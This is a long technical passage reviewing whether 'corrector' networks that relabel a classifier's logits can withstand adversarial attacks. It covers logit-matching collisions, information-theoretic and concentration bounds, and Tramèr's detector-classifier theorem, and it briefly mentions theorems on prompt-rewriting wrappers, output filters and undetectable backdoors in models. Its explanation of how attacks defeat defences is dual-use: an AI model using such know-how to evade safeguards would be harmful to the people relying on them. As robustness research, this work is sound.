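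The same study includes a defence that looks more like a corrector. It makes randomly resized copies of an image, runs the base classifier on each, and has a second network predict the class from the resulting probabilities. Against the full-data attack, it did about one percentage point worse than no defence on both datasets. Mahmood and colleagues attribute this to the base network's image-processing layers, which the defence leaves almost unchanged. Li and colleagues also leave the base classifier unchanged, but unlike this defence, theirs is trained on attacked images, so the result may not apply to their corrector.

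### Should a defence rely on secrecy?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about the system except the key. Designs can leak, and a key is much easier to replace than a whole system. Security researchers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle far beyond ciphers, and often use it to argue for testing defences against attackers with full knowledge.

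Random Logit Scaling comes closest to following the principle, since its random factors act as a key that changes with every query. DLD's secret would be two fixed numbers, and Fu and colleagues published the values they used. An attacker couldn't guess a corrector's weights, but doesn't need them for logit matching.

Chen and colleagues reply that real attackers and defenders are "double-blind", so an attacker does not know which defence a service uses and needs queries and effort to find out. This is reasonable for some deployments, because a service can charge for queries, limit them, or look for long runs of nearly identical images. An attack that needs 3,000 queries is much easier to notice than one that needs 100. But to use the reversing attacks, an attacker only had to suspect that the scores were misleading, and did not need the model's weights or the exact shape of the curve.

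Attacks with limited access can also expose weaknesses that attacks with full access miss. Mahmood and colleagues point out that in cryptology, a system secure against an attacker with full access is also secure against one with less. This rule often fails in tests of classifiers, because gradient masking can stop a white-box attack without stopping a query attack. An attacker with full access could also send queries, so the exception arises from which attacks researchers choose to run.

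To show that a fixed corrector can be evaded, a successful attack with limited access is as good as any other, because anyone can check the altered image. A failed attack shows only that one search, with a given number of queries, did not find such an image. Testing Li and colleagues' corrector with Square Attack would still take little compute. At 2,500 queries for each of 1,000 images, it would need at most 2.5 million runs of the base classifier, slightly fewer than they needed to record the logits of the clean and attacked training images.

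## Is there an attack that no corrector can undo, even after retraining?

A defender can respond to any attack by training a new corrector on its results, but this works only if the attacked logits still contain some clue to the right class. If pictures from two classes end up with exactly the same logits, no corrector can get both right, whatever its size or training. The proof takes a few lines, but showing that an attacker can produce enough of these collisions on a real network without exceeding the budget is much harder.

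### Why every corrector fails on a collision

Suppose the toy pictures gain a fourth pixel, which is bright in cats and dark in dogs but has no effect on the base classifier's logits. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1, and alters one cat picture and one dog picture like this:

| Picture | Pixels | Logits (cat, dog, fox) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, unaltered | (0.6, 0.5, 0.2, 0.9) | (6, 5, 2) |
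| Cat, altered | (0.56, 0.555, 0.18, 0.9) | (5.6, 5.55, 1.8) |
| Dog, altered | (0.56, 0.555, 0.18, 0.1) | (5.6, 5.55, 1.8) |
| Dog, unaltered | (0.52, 0.61, 0.16, 0.1) | (5.2, 6.1, 1.6) |

No pixel changes by more than 0.055. The altered pictures still differ clearly in the fourth pixel, so a classifier that used it could separate them. But the corrector receives the same logits, (5.6, 5.55, 1.8), for both the cat and the dog, so it gives them the same label and gets at least one wrong.

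In general, let u and v be images from different classes, and let ũ and ṽ be permitted versions of them with z(ũ) = z(ṽ). Then for every function g,

g(z(ũ)) = g(z(ṽ))

so the corrected classifier gives both images the same label, which is wrong for at least one of them. The proof assumes nothing about how the defender chose g. Even training on ũ and ṽ themselves, with their correct labels, would not help.

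Nor would a random corrector. Let q_u be the probability that it gives the right class for ũ, and q_v the same for ṽ. Identical logits lead to identical probabilities for every answer, and the probabilities of two different answers cannot add up to more than 1, so

q_u + q_v ≤ 1

The corrector therefore makes at least one error per pair on average. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) uses the same step for images from two classes that an attacker can turn into the same picture. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for models that answer questions about images. If two images with opposite correct answers reach the model as identical data, the model's average accuracy on the pair is exactly one half, and further reasoning or repeated sampling cannot raise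 it.

Logit matching is the special case in which only one picture changes. If an altered cat has exactly the same logits as an ordinary dog picture, the corrector must get one of them wrong. A defender can choose to get the dog wrong, but that lowers accuracy on clean images.

### From one pair to a test set

Suppose a test set of n images contains M colliding pairs, and no image belongs to more than one pair. Every corrector makes at least one error on each pair, so

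err(g, A) ≥ M/n for every g

where A is the attack that gives each paired image its colliding version and leaves the other images alone. With n = 1,000 and M = 400, there are 800 images in pairs and 200 left over. The best possible corrector gets all 200 right and one image from each pair, which makes 600. Its robust error is at least 40 per cent and its robust accuracy at most 60 per cent.

The attacker fixes A before the defender trains anything, and the same A works against every corrector, as the strongest form of the open question requires.

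The pairs must not overlap, because if one cat picture collides with 400 dog pictures, the corrector can output "dog" every time and make only one error. Similarly, the bound does not guarantee that an attacker with just one cat picture can get it misclassified, because the corrector may output "cat" whenever a cat picture collides with another animal's and make its errors on the other animals.

Counting pairs can also understate the damage when there are more than two classes. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) give an example with three equally common images from different classes. If an attacker can move all three to the same point, no classifier can average more than one third accuracy. If the attacker can bring any two together but not all three, a classifier that picks at random between the two possible answers gets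 each image right half the time. Pair counting would allow two thirds accuracy, because only one pair can be formed from three images without using an image twice.

Dai and colleagues compute the exact limit with a linear program. If p_v is the share of the test set that image v represents, and q_v is the probability of classifying it correctly under attack, the program is

maximise Σ p_v q_v, subject to q_v ≥ 0 and Σ_{v in S} q_v ≤ 1

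for every set S of images from different classes that the attacker can bring to the same point. They applied it to pixels, but it works equally well for correctors if "the same point" means the same list of logits. A companion program gives the attacker's best random strategy and has the same value. Once both sides may randomise, it therefore no longer matters who moves last.

### Sending every picture to the same logits

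In the most extreme case, an attack gives every image the same list of logits. The corrector then produces the same output for every image, so its accuracy cannot exceed the share of images in the most common class. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images in each of 1,000 classes, which would limit every corrector to 0.1 per cent accuracy.

A service could easily notice thousands of identical outputs. The attacker could avoid this by matching each picture to a guide chosen at random, regardless of the picture's own class. The attacked logits would then look exactly like those of ordinary photographs and contain no information about the true class.

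Retraining with Li and colleagues' recipe would not help against such an attack. Suppose the matches are exact and one of the guides is a photograph of a goldfish. During training, about 30 per cent of the cases with those logits are the clean photograph, labelled "goldfish". The other 70 per cent are altered pictures from all 1,000 classes, at about 0.07 per cent per class. The corrector minimises its loss by giving "goldfish" the highest score, which is the wrong answer the attacker wanted for the altered pictures.

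### How close do real networks come?

No one has shown such complete control over the logits of a large network, but several experiments have come close. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) altered photographs so that the last hidden layer of CaffeNet, an older ImageNet network, had nearly the same values as it did for an unrelated "guide" image. CaffeNet computes its logits from this layer by a linear formula. Each pixel could change by at most 10/255, less than the 16/255 in Li and colleagues' experiments. Across more than 20,000 pairs, the altered photograph's values were often closer to the guide's than any other image's were. In a separate test of 100 random pairs, CaffeNet gave 95 of the altered photographs the guide's label.

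Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, had similar success with ResNet-50. Small changes consistently brought a picture close to its target in the last hidden layer of a normally trained network, but an adversarially trained one required changes much larger than those used in its training. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports the same contrast. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) reports that unnoticeable changes also produce close matches in vision transformers.

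Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, matched logits exactly by building an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards. Its final layer contains the 1,000 logits and a much longer list of values that play no part in the classification. They combined the logits of one photograph with the other values of a second and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the logits of the first. The classifier's error rate was 29.5 per cent, similar to an ordinary network's, so poor accuracy does not explain the result. But they placed no limit on how far the new image could be from either photograph, and when they tried an ordinary ResNet-152, the logits matched only approximately.

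### When the logits nearly match

A near-match does not prove that every corrector fails. Cakiroglu and colleagues point out that if two images differ at all in the data a model receives, some function can always tell them apart.

For a corrector, the cost of doing so is steepness. Suppose it puts the right class ahead of the other by at least m for both images, whose logits are a distance d apart. The gap between the two corrected scores then has to change by 2m over that distance. If K is again the most that the gap can change per unit of distance,

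K ≥ 2m/d

For m = 1 and d = 0.001, K must be at least 2,000. A corrector that copied its input would have K ≈ 1.4. Standard training might produce such a steep function on its training images, but it would help with new images only if the tiny remaining differences followed a pattern related to the true class. They sometimes do, since the detectors that Hosseini and colleagues retrained on logit mimicry caught most of it. A steep corrector also makes an end-to-end attack easier, because changing the logits by 0.001 is enough to flip the answer.

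An attacker can try to hide the leftover difference with randomness. If two images are equally likely, Cakiroglu and colleagues give the best possible accuracy on the pair as

½ (1 + TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two images' outputs have the same probability distribution and 1 if those distributions do not overlap. Suppose the attacker steers both images towards the same target plus a random offset, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each logit, and the results always end up 0.01 apart. If the offsets follow a normal distribution, TV is about 0.08, and no corrector can be right more than about 54 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that the search misses its target by the same amount every time. Real misses would vary, and the variation might reveal something about the class.

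### Turning a near-match into an exact one

ResNet-50 has far more pixel values than logits, so an attacker has many ways to remove a small remaining difference. Fixing one smooth output of a network normally removes only one dimension from the set of possible images. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) used this freedom to turn a photograph of a goose into what looked like a terrier, while ResNet-50 remained highly confident that it was a goose. Fixing all 1,000 logits would normally still leave 149,528 of the 150,528 dimensions.

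The size of the final adjustment follows from linear algebra. Let r = z(ṽ) − z(ũ) be the remaining difference, and let J be the Jacobian at ũ, the table of 1,000 × 150,528 derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels. In a ReLU network, small changes δ have an exactly linear effect, so the attacker needs to solve Jδ = r. The shortest solution is

δ = Jᵀ (J Jᵀ)⁻¹ r, with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖r‖₂ / σ_min

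where σ_min is the smallest singular value of J. It measures how strongly the pixels affect the combination of logits that is hardest to move. This derivation is valid only under three conditions:

- J must have full rank, so that σ_min is above zero. DenseNet-121 computes its 1,000 logits from only 1,024 features, so it would fail this condition if more than 24 of them were switched off.
- The step must not switch any ReLU on or off. If it does, the attacker can recompute J and take another step, but this may not converge.
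- The image must still have room to change within the budget. PGD pushes many pixels to the edge of their range, so the attacker might run the matching at 15/255 and keep the last 1/255 for the adjustment.

If the remaining difference has length 0.01 and σ_min is 0.1, the adjustment has length at most 0.1. Spread evenly over the image, an adjustment of that length changes each pixel value by less than 0.07 of a brightness level. σ_min would have to be measured on the network and images in question to find out whether it is that large in practice.

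Ordinary image files store brightness in 8 bits, as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a public service that accepts only image files would round away such tiny adjustments. Experiments like Li and colleagues' can avoid this problem because research code usually passes altered images to the network as decimals.

Exact collisions probably still exist with whole-number pixels. At 16/255, a pixel value can take up to 33 levels, so an image can have up to 33¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ permitted versions, a number with about 228,600 digits. The number of possible lists of 1,000 32-bit logits has fewer than 9,700 digits, so a huge number of permitted versions of a single image must share the same logits. This counting argument does not guarantee a collision between two classes, but it suggests that rounding makes collisions hard to find without removing them.

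Cakiroglu and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they looked for images that become identical after a model shrinks them. They first solved the problem in decimals and rounded the results, but none of the 72 candidates matched exactly, and about 1 per cent of the output values still differed. They succeeded when they used only whole numbers. For example, when a common method called bicubic resampling halves an image's size, adding 1, −3, 3 and −1, or any whole multiple of that pattern, to the brightness of four neighbouring columns doesn't change the result. They used such patterns to add different numbers of marks to two images that still gave the model identical data. All 18 pairs whose outputs they compared had exactly equal scores.

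If an image classifier shrank its inputs in this way, such pairs would have identical logits, and no corrector could separate them. But ImageNet labels rarely depend on a few faint marks. The resizing step is also linear and fairly simple, whereas a collision inside ResNet-50 would have to persist through about 50 layers.

### Searching for collisions in a trained network

In their study of frozen feature extractors, Bhagoji and colleagues searched for exact collisions inside small trained networks. They represented a two-class test as a conflict graph, in which each image is a point and a line joins two images of different classes if permitted changes can give them the same features (the values at the layer being studied). For any two joined images, the probabilities of classifying each correctly under attack can add up to at most 1.

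They also prove the converse, that if a set of success probabilities obeys this rule on every line, some classifier that uses only the features achieves it. The complete graph therefore gives the exact limit. With two classes and equally weighted images, that limit is M/n, where M is the largest possible number of separate pairs. An incomplete graph is still useful, because missing lines can only make the limit look less strict than it is.

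To draw the graph, they look for the smallest budget at which two images can collide. For raw pixels and the ℓ2 norm, it is half the distance between the images. For a linear layer, both images should move to the features of their midpoint, and the budget is

½ ‖Vᵀ(v − u)‖₂

where the columns of V are perpendicular directions, each of length 1, that span everything the layer responds to. Differences in other directions can stay. In the toy example with four pixels, making the cat and dog pictures identical takes an ℓ2 budget of 0.41. Making only their logits identical takes 0.07, because the logits ignore the fourth pixel.

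ReLUs make the search harder because the formula changes whenever one switches on or off. Bhagoji and colleagues start with both images moved to their midpoint, where they are identical and so collide at every layer. They keep the pattern of active ReLUs fixed and solve a convex optimisation problem for the smallest budget that still gives a collision. The solution also shows which ReLUs are preventing a smaller budget. They switch those ReLUs and repeat until the budget stops shrinking. The search always ends with a real collision, but one with a smaller budget may exist.

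The experiments used pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with ℓ2 budgets between 2 and 6. In a fully connected network with three layers, the lowest possible loss rose after the first linear layer, then rose considerably after the first set of ReLUs. The second linear layer added little, and the second set of ReLUs added a measurable amount, particularly without adversarial training. ReLUs cause collisions because they turn all negative values into zero. The lowest possible loss was higher in narrower networks, but a convolutional layer on its own did not raise it, because the layer produced more values than it received.

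Adversarial training generally made collisions harder to produce, but with diminishing returns. Some layers that Bhagoji and colleagues trained with a large budget were less robust than layers trained with a smaller one. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, produced a less robust first layer than the standard method, though the difference largely disappeared by the second set of ReLUs.

These limits for hidden layers also apply to correctors, because two images with the same values at a hidden layer have the same values at every later layer, including the logits. For these small networks, at some budgets no corrector can avoid a certain amount of error, even with retraining. Part of that error comes from images that already conflict in their pixels, which limits all classifiers, and the hidden layers add to it. The minimum error at the logits could be higher than this, but not lower.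 The increase is probably large in networks that reduce many features to a few scores, since Bhagoji and colleagues found the most damage at layers that reduce the effective number of dimensions.

They also tried to find collisions with a modified version of Auto-PGD, the form of PGD used in AutoAttack, but it was far less effective than their own search. So if a gradient attack finds no exact collisions in a large network, that is weak evidence that there are none. Their search would have to be considerably faster to work on ImageNet networks.

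### How much information about the class is left?

An attack can limit every corrector without exact collisions if it leaves too little information about the class in the logits. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. It is 0 if A and B are independent, and identifying one of ten equally common classes takes log 10 ≈ 2.30 nats.

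Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, used this to limit every classifier that receives only a given representation of an image, such as its logits. Their result relies on Fano's inequality, which relates information to the chance of guessing correctly. For K equally common classes, it implies

robust accuracy ≤ (I_worst + log 2) / log K

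where I_worst is the least information between the altered images and their logits that any permitted attack can leave. The attack that minimises it does not depend on the corrector, so the limit would survive retraining.

For ten classes, I_worst = 0 gives 0.693/2.303, or 30.1 per cent. The inequality is loose here, because logits with no information would allow only 10 per cent accuracy. I_worst = 1.08 gives 1.773/2.303, or 77.0 per cent.

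Zhu and colleagues estimated I_worst for several CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255. For networks with standard training, both the estimate and the accuracy under PGD were close to zero. The robust networks had about 50 per cent accuracy under attack. The highest estimate was 1.08, for an adversarially trained DenseNet-121. If the estimates were exact, no corrector on one of the standard networks could exceed about 30 per cent accuracy.

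These estimates do not prove a limit on accuracy, however, because that requires a figure that the true information cannot exceed. They come from training another neural network to distinguish an image's own logits from those of other images. The better this network performs, the higher the estimate, so imperfect training makes the estimate too low. This seems to have happened here. For clean images, no standard network had an estimate above 1.25 nats, which would limit accuracy to about 84 per cent, yet one of Zhu and colleagues' standard networks classified 86.3 per cent correctly.

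Using the mutual information between images and logits causes another problem. It is infinite if images vary continuously and a deterministic network computes logits that vary continuously too, because each image fixes its logits to infinitely many decimal places. The bound then places no limit on accuracy, unless an attack can force the logits into a limited set of values. The bound can also be useless with finite data. If 10,000 equally likely images all have different logits, the information is log 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats, and the formula gives an upper limit on accuracy of about 430 per cent. Most of that information identifies the particular image and may have nothing to do with its class.

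The proof that Zhu and colleagues give contains the remedy, because it first bounds accuracy by information about the label. For a fixed attack A and every corrector g,

1 − err(g, A) ≤ (I(Y; z(A(X))) + log 2) / log K

where X is a random test image and Y is its label. Label information can never exceed log K, so it is always finite. It falls to zero when the attacked logits have the same distribution for every class, as in the attack with random guides. This version also holds for attacks that leak the true label and so add label information to the logits.

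It is still difficult to find an upper limit on how much information attacked logits contain about the class. A corrector that does well on them proves that they contain some, but one that does badly may only need more data or a better design. Repeated failures by strong correctors would be good evidence that the information is limited, but not proof.

Zhu and colleagues ran a related test on CIFAR-10. They trained an encoder without labels to turn each image into 64 numbers, froze it, and trained a small classifier on those numbers. With ordinary training, the classifier had 58.8 per cent accuracy on clean images and 0.2 per cent under PGD. When they trained it against attacks on the whole system, as a defender would to make a corrector robust, its accuracy under attack rose to only 15.1 per cent and its clean accuracy fell to 29.8 per cent. The same kind of classifier reached 31.5 per cent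 accuracy under attack when they trained the encoder to keep its information under attack.

The 64 numbers were not logits, and this classifier had to learn the classes from scratch, so the result does not directly measure what a corrector could do. It does show that training a second network may achieve little when the first is frozen and fragile. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the same procedure gave 19.59 per cent accuracy on both clean and attacked images. That is the share of the most common digit in the test set, so the classifier had apparently learnt to give every image the same answer.

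## Do general impossibility theorems settle the question?

Some theorems limit the robustness of any classifier, including one whose logits are corrected, when the images and the attacker meet certain assumptions. Photographs mostly seem not to meet these assumptions, and none of the theorems shows that an attacker can evade Li and colleagues' defence within 16/255. A related theorem about detectors is more useful because it helps to judge whether a reported accuracy is believable.

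### Concentration of measure

Suppose an image consists of 150,528 values, as many as ResNet-50 usually takes, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. A classifier calls the image "bright" if the average value is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. Because there are so many values, their average is within 0.0026 of 0.5 for about 99.95 per cent of these images. An attacker can therefore flip the label of almost any image by changing every value by less than one brightness level out of 255. This change has an ℓ2 length of about 1, whereas the all-black and all-white images are 388 apart.

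Concentration of measure is the general form of this effect. In many high-dimensional spaces, any set with a reasonable share of the probability lies close to almost every point. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, applied this to the set of images that a classifier gets wrong. Even if that set holds 1 per cent of the images, expanding it a little covers half of them, and a little more covers nearly all. An attacker can then move almost any image into the set with a small change. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can also find such changes efficiently when the parts of an input are independent.

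Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, worked out a bound for images with values between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. The share of that class that the classifier gets wrong, either at once or after an ℓ2 change of at most ε, is at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density of the class, compared with a density of 1 for images spread evenly over all the possibilities. In the brightness example, each class fills half the space, so U = 2. For ε = 1, the exponential is 0.00187, dividing by 2π gives 0.0003, and the bound is 99.94 per cent. The true figure for the brightness rule is 99.95 per cent, so the bound is very nearly exact.

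Li and colleagues' budget limits each value separately, which makes the bound much weaker. The formula also holds for the ℓ∞ norm, but at ε = 16/255 it gives a negative number. A sharper version guarantees 12.5 per cent for the same two classes. No theorem could guarantee more, because a classifier can use a single value, and the attacker can then flip its answer only when that value is within 16/255 of 0.5, which gives the same 12.5 per cent. With 1,000 equal classes, the sharper version guarantees about 42 per cent.

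These figures all assume that images are spread evenly over the possibilities. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually alike, so photographs fill a tiny part of the space and U is enormous. If every value were limited to 90 per cent of its range, U would be about 10⁶⁸⁸⁸, and the ℓ2 formula would guarantee nothing for changes shorter than about 50. Changing every value by 16/255 gives a length of only 24. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the exact distribution of real images, and call the question in their title ill-posed.

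In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) replaced the even spread with the more realistic assumption that images come from a smooth generative model, which turns a list of random numbers into a picture. If moving those numbers by a distance t never changes the picture by more than L · t, and no class holds more than half of the images, an ℓ2 change of length 2L is enough to alter the label of at least 83 per cent of them. They also proved that if two classifiers disagree on a share δ of images, a single change of length 2L alters both labels for at least 83 per cent minus 2δ of images. Under their assumptions, there would therefore often be a change to an image that works against both a corrector and a retrained version of it.

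However, their estimate for CIFAR-10 does not guarantee an adversarial change within the usual budget. By their bound, at least a quarter of images have an adversarial change whose ℓ2 norm is at most a tenth of a typical image's. That is about 2.8 if a typical pixel value is 0.5, whereas the usual budget of 8/255 per pixel value allows at most 1.7. The adversarially trained network they tested failed at changes about fifty times smaller than the bound.

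*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) proves a theorem that requires concentration only within each class. If a classifier gets 1 per cent of a class wrong, its robust accuracy on that class starts to collapse at an ℓ2 budget of about 3σ, where σ measures the natural noise in the class, and is at most 1 per cent by about 6σ. The theorem covers many well-behaved distributions, but to apply it to photographs, one would have to show that they satisfy its condition and find σ.

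### Do photographs meet the assumption?

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, devised a way to test this on real datasets, and Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, made it much more accurate. Both teams look for a set that contains about 5 per cent of the images but grows as little as possible when they expand it by the attacker's budget. If the data were strongly concentrated, every set of that size would grow to cover almost all the images.

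Prescott and colleagues used sets with a single flat border, for which the distance to any image has a simple formula. On CIFAR-10 they found one that held 5.2 per cent of the test images and grew to only 6.3 per cent when expanded by 8/255. A classifier that made all its mistakes inside the original set would have a robust accuracy of about 93.7 per cent at 8/255 and about 92.7 per cent at 16/255. Concentration alone therefore cannot explain why real classifiers do so much worse, although building this classifier would require knowing the right label for every image outside the set. Prescott and colleagues did not test ImageNet. The true limit may also be stricter, since their method ignores where the classes lie, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that labels are essential to finding it.

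Human vision also suggests that a robust classifier is possible, because people usually recognise a photograph after changes of this size. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision is robust, then a smooth, high-dimensional generative model, which their theorem assumes, cannot correctly describe natural images. This evidence is less reassuring for logit correction, because a person sees the whole picture and a corrector receives only the information that ResNet-50 has kept.

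### How close are the classes?

Optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another, does take the labels into account. In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) describe robust classification as a game in which the attacker may move each image by up to ε but can't change its class, and the defender then picks the best classifier for the result. The defender's lowest possible error depends on how much the attacker can make the classes overlap.

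For a finite set of images, this is the collision count from the previous section, applied to pixels instead of logits. An attacker can turn two images into the same image only if they are at most 2ε apart. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, a cat image and a dog image would have to differ by at most 16 brightness levels in each of their 3,072 values, which real photographs almost never do. Prescott and colleagues report that an earlier transport bound, by Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), is close to zero under the ℓ∞ norm, so it permits a classifier with nearly perfect robust accuracy.

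A limit estimated from a finite sample tends to be too lenient, because a larger sample could include closer pairs of images. Kim and Kwon give formulas for the random variation in such estimates. One describes how the estimates vary around their own average, which may differ from the true limit. Another describes how they vary around the true limit, but only for a smoothed version of the problem.

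In the four-pixel toy example, giving the cat and dog pictures the same logits took a much smaller budget than making the pictures identical. So a tight limit on correctors is much more likely to come from the base classifier than from the images.

### Accuracy against robustness

Tsipras and colleagues (2018) proved that for some tasks, high accuracy rules out robustness. In their example, which Dohmatob retells, each input belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong feature, which equals the class 70 per cent of the time and the opposite class otherwise. It also has many weak features, each equal to a small number η times the class, plus random noise with standard deviation 1.

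With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, their average is about 0.03 for class +1 and −0.03 for class −1, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The sign of the average gives the right class 99.9 per cent of the time. But an attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 can reverse the average, which makes the same rule wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 70 per cent of the time, with or without the attack.

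No classifier can avoid this. After the attack, inputs from class +1 have the same weak features as genuine inputs from class −1. The only difference is that the strong feature is +1 in 70 per cent of the attacked inputs and 30 per cent of the genuine ones, so any given input is at most 7/3 times as common among the attacked inputs as among the genuine ones. If a classifier labels 1 per cent of genuine −1 inputs as +1, it can correctly label at most 2.3 per cent of the attacked inputs as +1.

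The theorem applies only if high accuracy depends on many weak clues that an attacker can reverse together. Standard networks may well rely on such clues, but the images may also contain stronger ones. A corrector is at a disadvantage compared with a new classifier, because it can use a stronger clue only if the logits still contain it.

### Hardness of learning

A robust classifier could exist and still be too hard to find. Tramèr (2022) notes in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that Bubeck and colleagues (2018) and Garg and colleagues (2020) constructed "unnatural" tasks for which learning a robust classifier is computationally infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) proves that for any learning algorithm limited to a polynomial number of examples, there is some target it cannot learn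 robustly. These results do not show that recognising photographs is one of the hard cases, and human vision suggests that some efficient process can do it.

Computational hardness may also protect the defender. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that every network meeting the paper's conditions contains pairs of nearly colliding inputs that no efficient algorithm can find, so a proof that collisions exist would not necessarily give an attacker a way to produce them. For ordinary ImageNet networks, though, gradient searches have already found inputs whose features nearly match those of an unrelated image.

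### Recent theorems about added defences

Most of the recent theorems about filters and other added defences concern language models. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) studies wrappers that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. It proves that a continuous wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged cannot make every output strictly safe. On a continuous path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one, the wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged, so by continuity it also leaves unchanged the first prompt that reaches the safety threshold.

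The theorem explicitly excludes filters that work on a model's output, so it doesn't cover a corrector. A similar argument about images would show only that a border between "cat" and "dog" exists somewhere, which is true of any classifier that uses both labels and has continuous scores. It would not show that the border lies within 16/255 of a photograph. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) discusses an earlier impossibility theorem about output filters, but those filters must recognise harmful text from a language model, and the proof relies on cryptography.

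*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) comes closest to the strongest form of the open question, which asks for one attack that beats every corrector. It considers one side that may use S units of computation against opponents limited to about the square root of S, such as a trillion against a million. For every classification task that such a small opponent could learn, it proves that there is a single attack that fools all the smaller defenders, a single defence that withstands all the smaller attackers, or both.

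If the first holds, the attacker can choose the inputs before seeing any model, and retraining would not help the defender. But the theorem does not establish which of the two exists for photographs. Its attacker has no limit on perturbation size and only has to send inputs that defenders cannot tell from natural ones. Its defenders may use any model their resources allow, whereas a corrector has to work with fixed logits, so a corrector could fail even on a task that has a good defence.

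### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr's main theorem links two kinds of defence. A detector here is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the right label or rejects. Tramèr proved that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2. Given a possibly altered image x̂, the classifier works as follows:

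- It runs the detector on x̂ and, if the detector gives a label, returns that label.
- If the detector rejects x̂, it searches all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.
- If there is no such image, it guesses.

To see why this works, suppose that the detector is robust on x at distance ε and that the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search cannot come back empty, since x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image x′ first, but by the triangle inequality

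d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so the detector's label for x′ is right as well. The same reasoning explains why a code that sends each bit three times can detect two errors but correct only one.

Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an input whenever the classifier assigns a different label to some image within ε/2 of it. This detector may reject more clean images. Both constructions are impractical because searching every image within a given distance is infeasible for a deep network.

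Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. The classifier built from a detector needs no extra training data, and the available evidence suggests that robustness is limited more by a shortage of data than by a shortage of computation. If a detector implies a classifier far better than any known one, it could therefore be a breakthrough, but it is much more likely that the evaluation was weak. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art at the time. One had a reported accuracy of 75 per cent on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75 per cent accuracy at 1.45. The best known classifier had 30 per cent at that budget. Most of the 14 detectors had never been tested against an adaptive attack.

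Passing the test is weak evidence that a detector is robust. Logit matching completely defeated one of the two that passed, Roth and colleagues' noise-based detector. It had passed because its results implied 66 per cent accuracy at 4/255, below the 79 per cent of the best classifier.

A corrector already gives every image a label, so its results need no conversion or halving of the budget. Li and colleagues reported 72.39 per cent accuracy on ImageNet under PGD at 16/255. The adversarially trained classifier that Tramèr used for comparison had 5 per cent robust accuracy at 13/255, a smaller budget. If 72.39 per cent were the corrector's robust accuracy, a small network trained on recorded logits would have achieved more than fourteen times the robust accuracy of that classifier. Li and colleagues did not present their result as a worst-case figure, and the comparison is a strong reason not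 to read it as one. The comparison doesn't prove that the worst-case accuracy is lower, since a real breakthrough would look equally implausible, and it doesn't help identify an attack that would work.

### When refusing to answer helps

By Tramèr's theorem, letting a defence reject inputs at most doubles the attack budget it can withstand. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) describes a setting in which the ability to reject determines whether the attack succeeds. The attacker makes a small change to an image that can move its features, the values in the network's last hidden layer, as far as the attacker likes, but in a random direction.

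In this setting, an attacker can defeat a classifier that must label every input. A ball around all the features can be made so large that shifting its centre to any one example hardly changes what it contains. The classifier assigns at least one class no more than half of the ball's volume. If the attacker starts from an example of that class and moves in a random direction, the chance of reaching a wrong label at some distance is nearly one half or more. This holds for almost every example of the class, however well separated the classes are.

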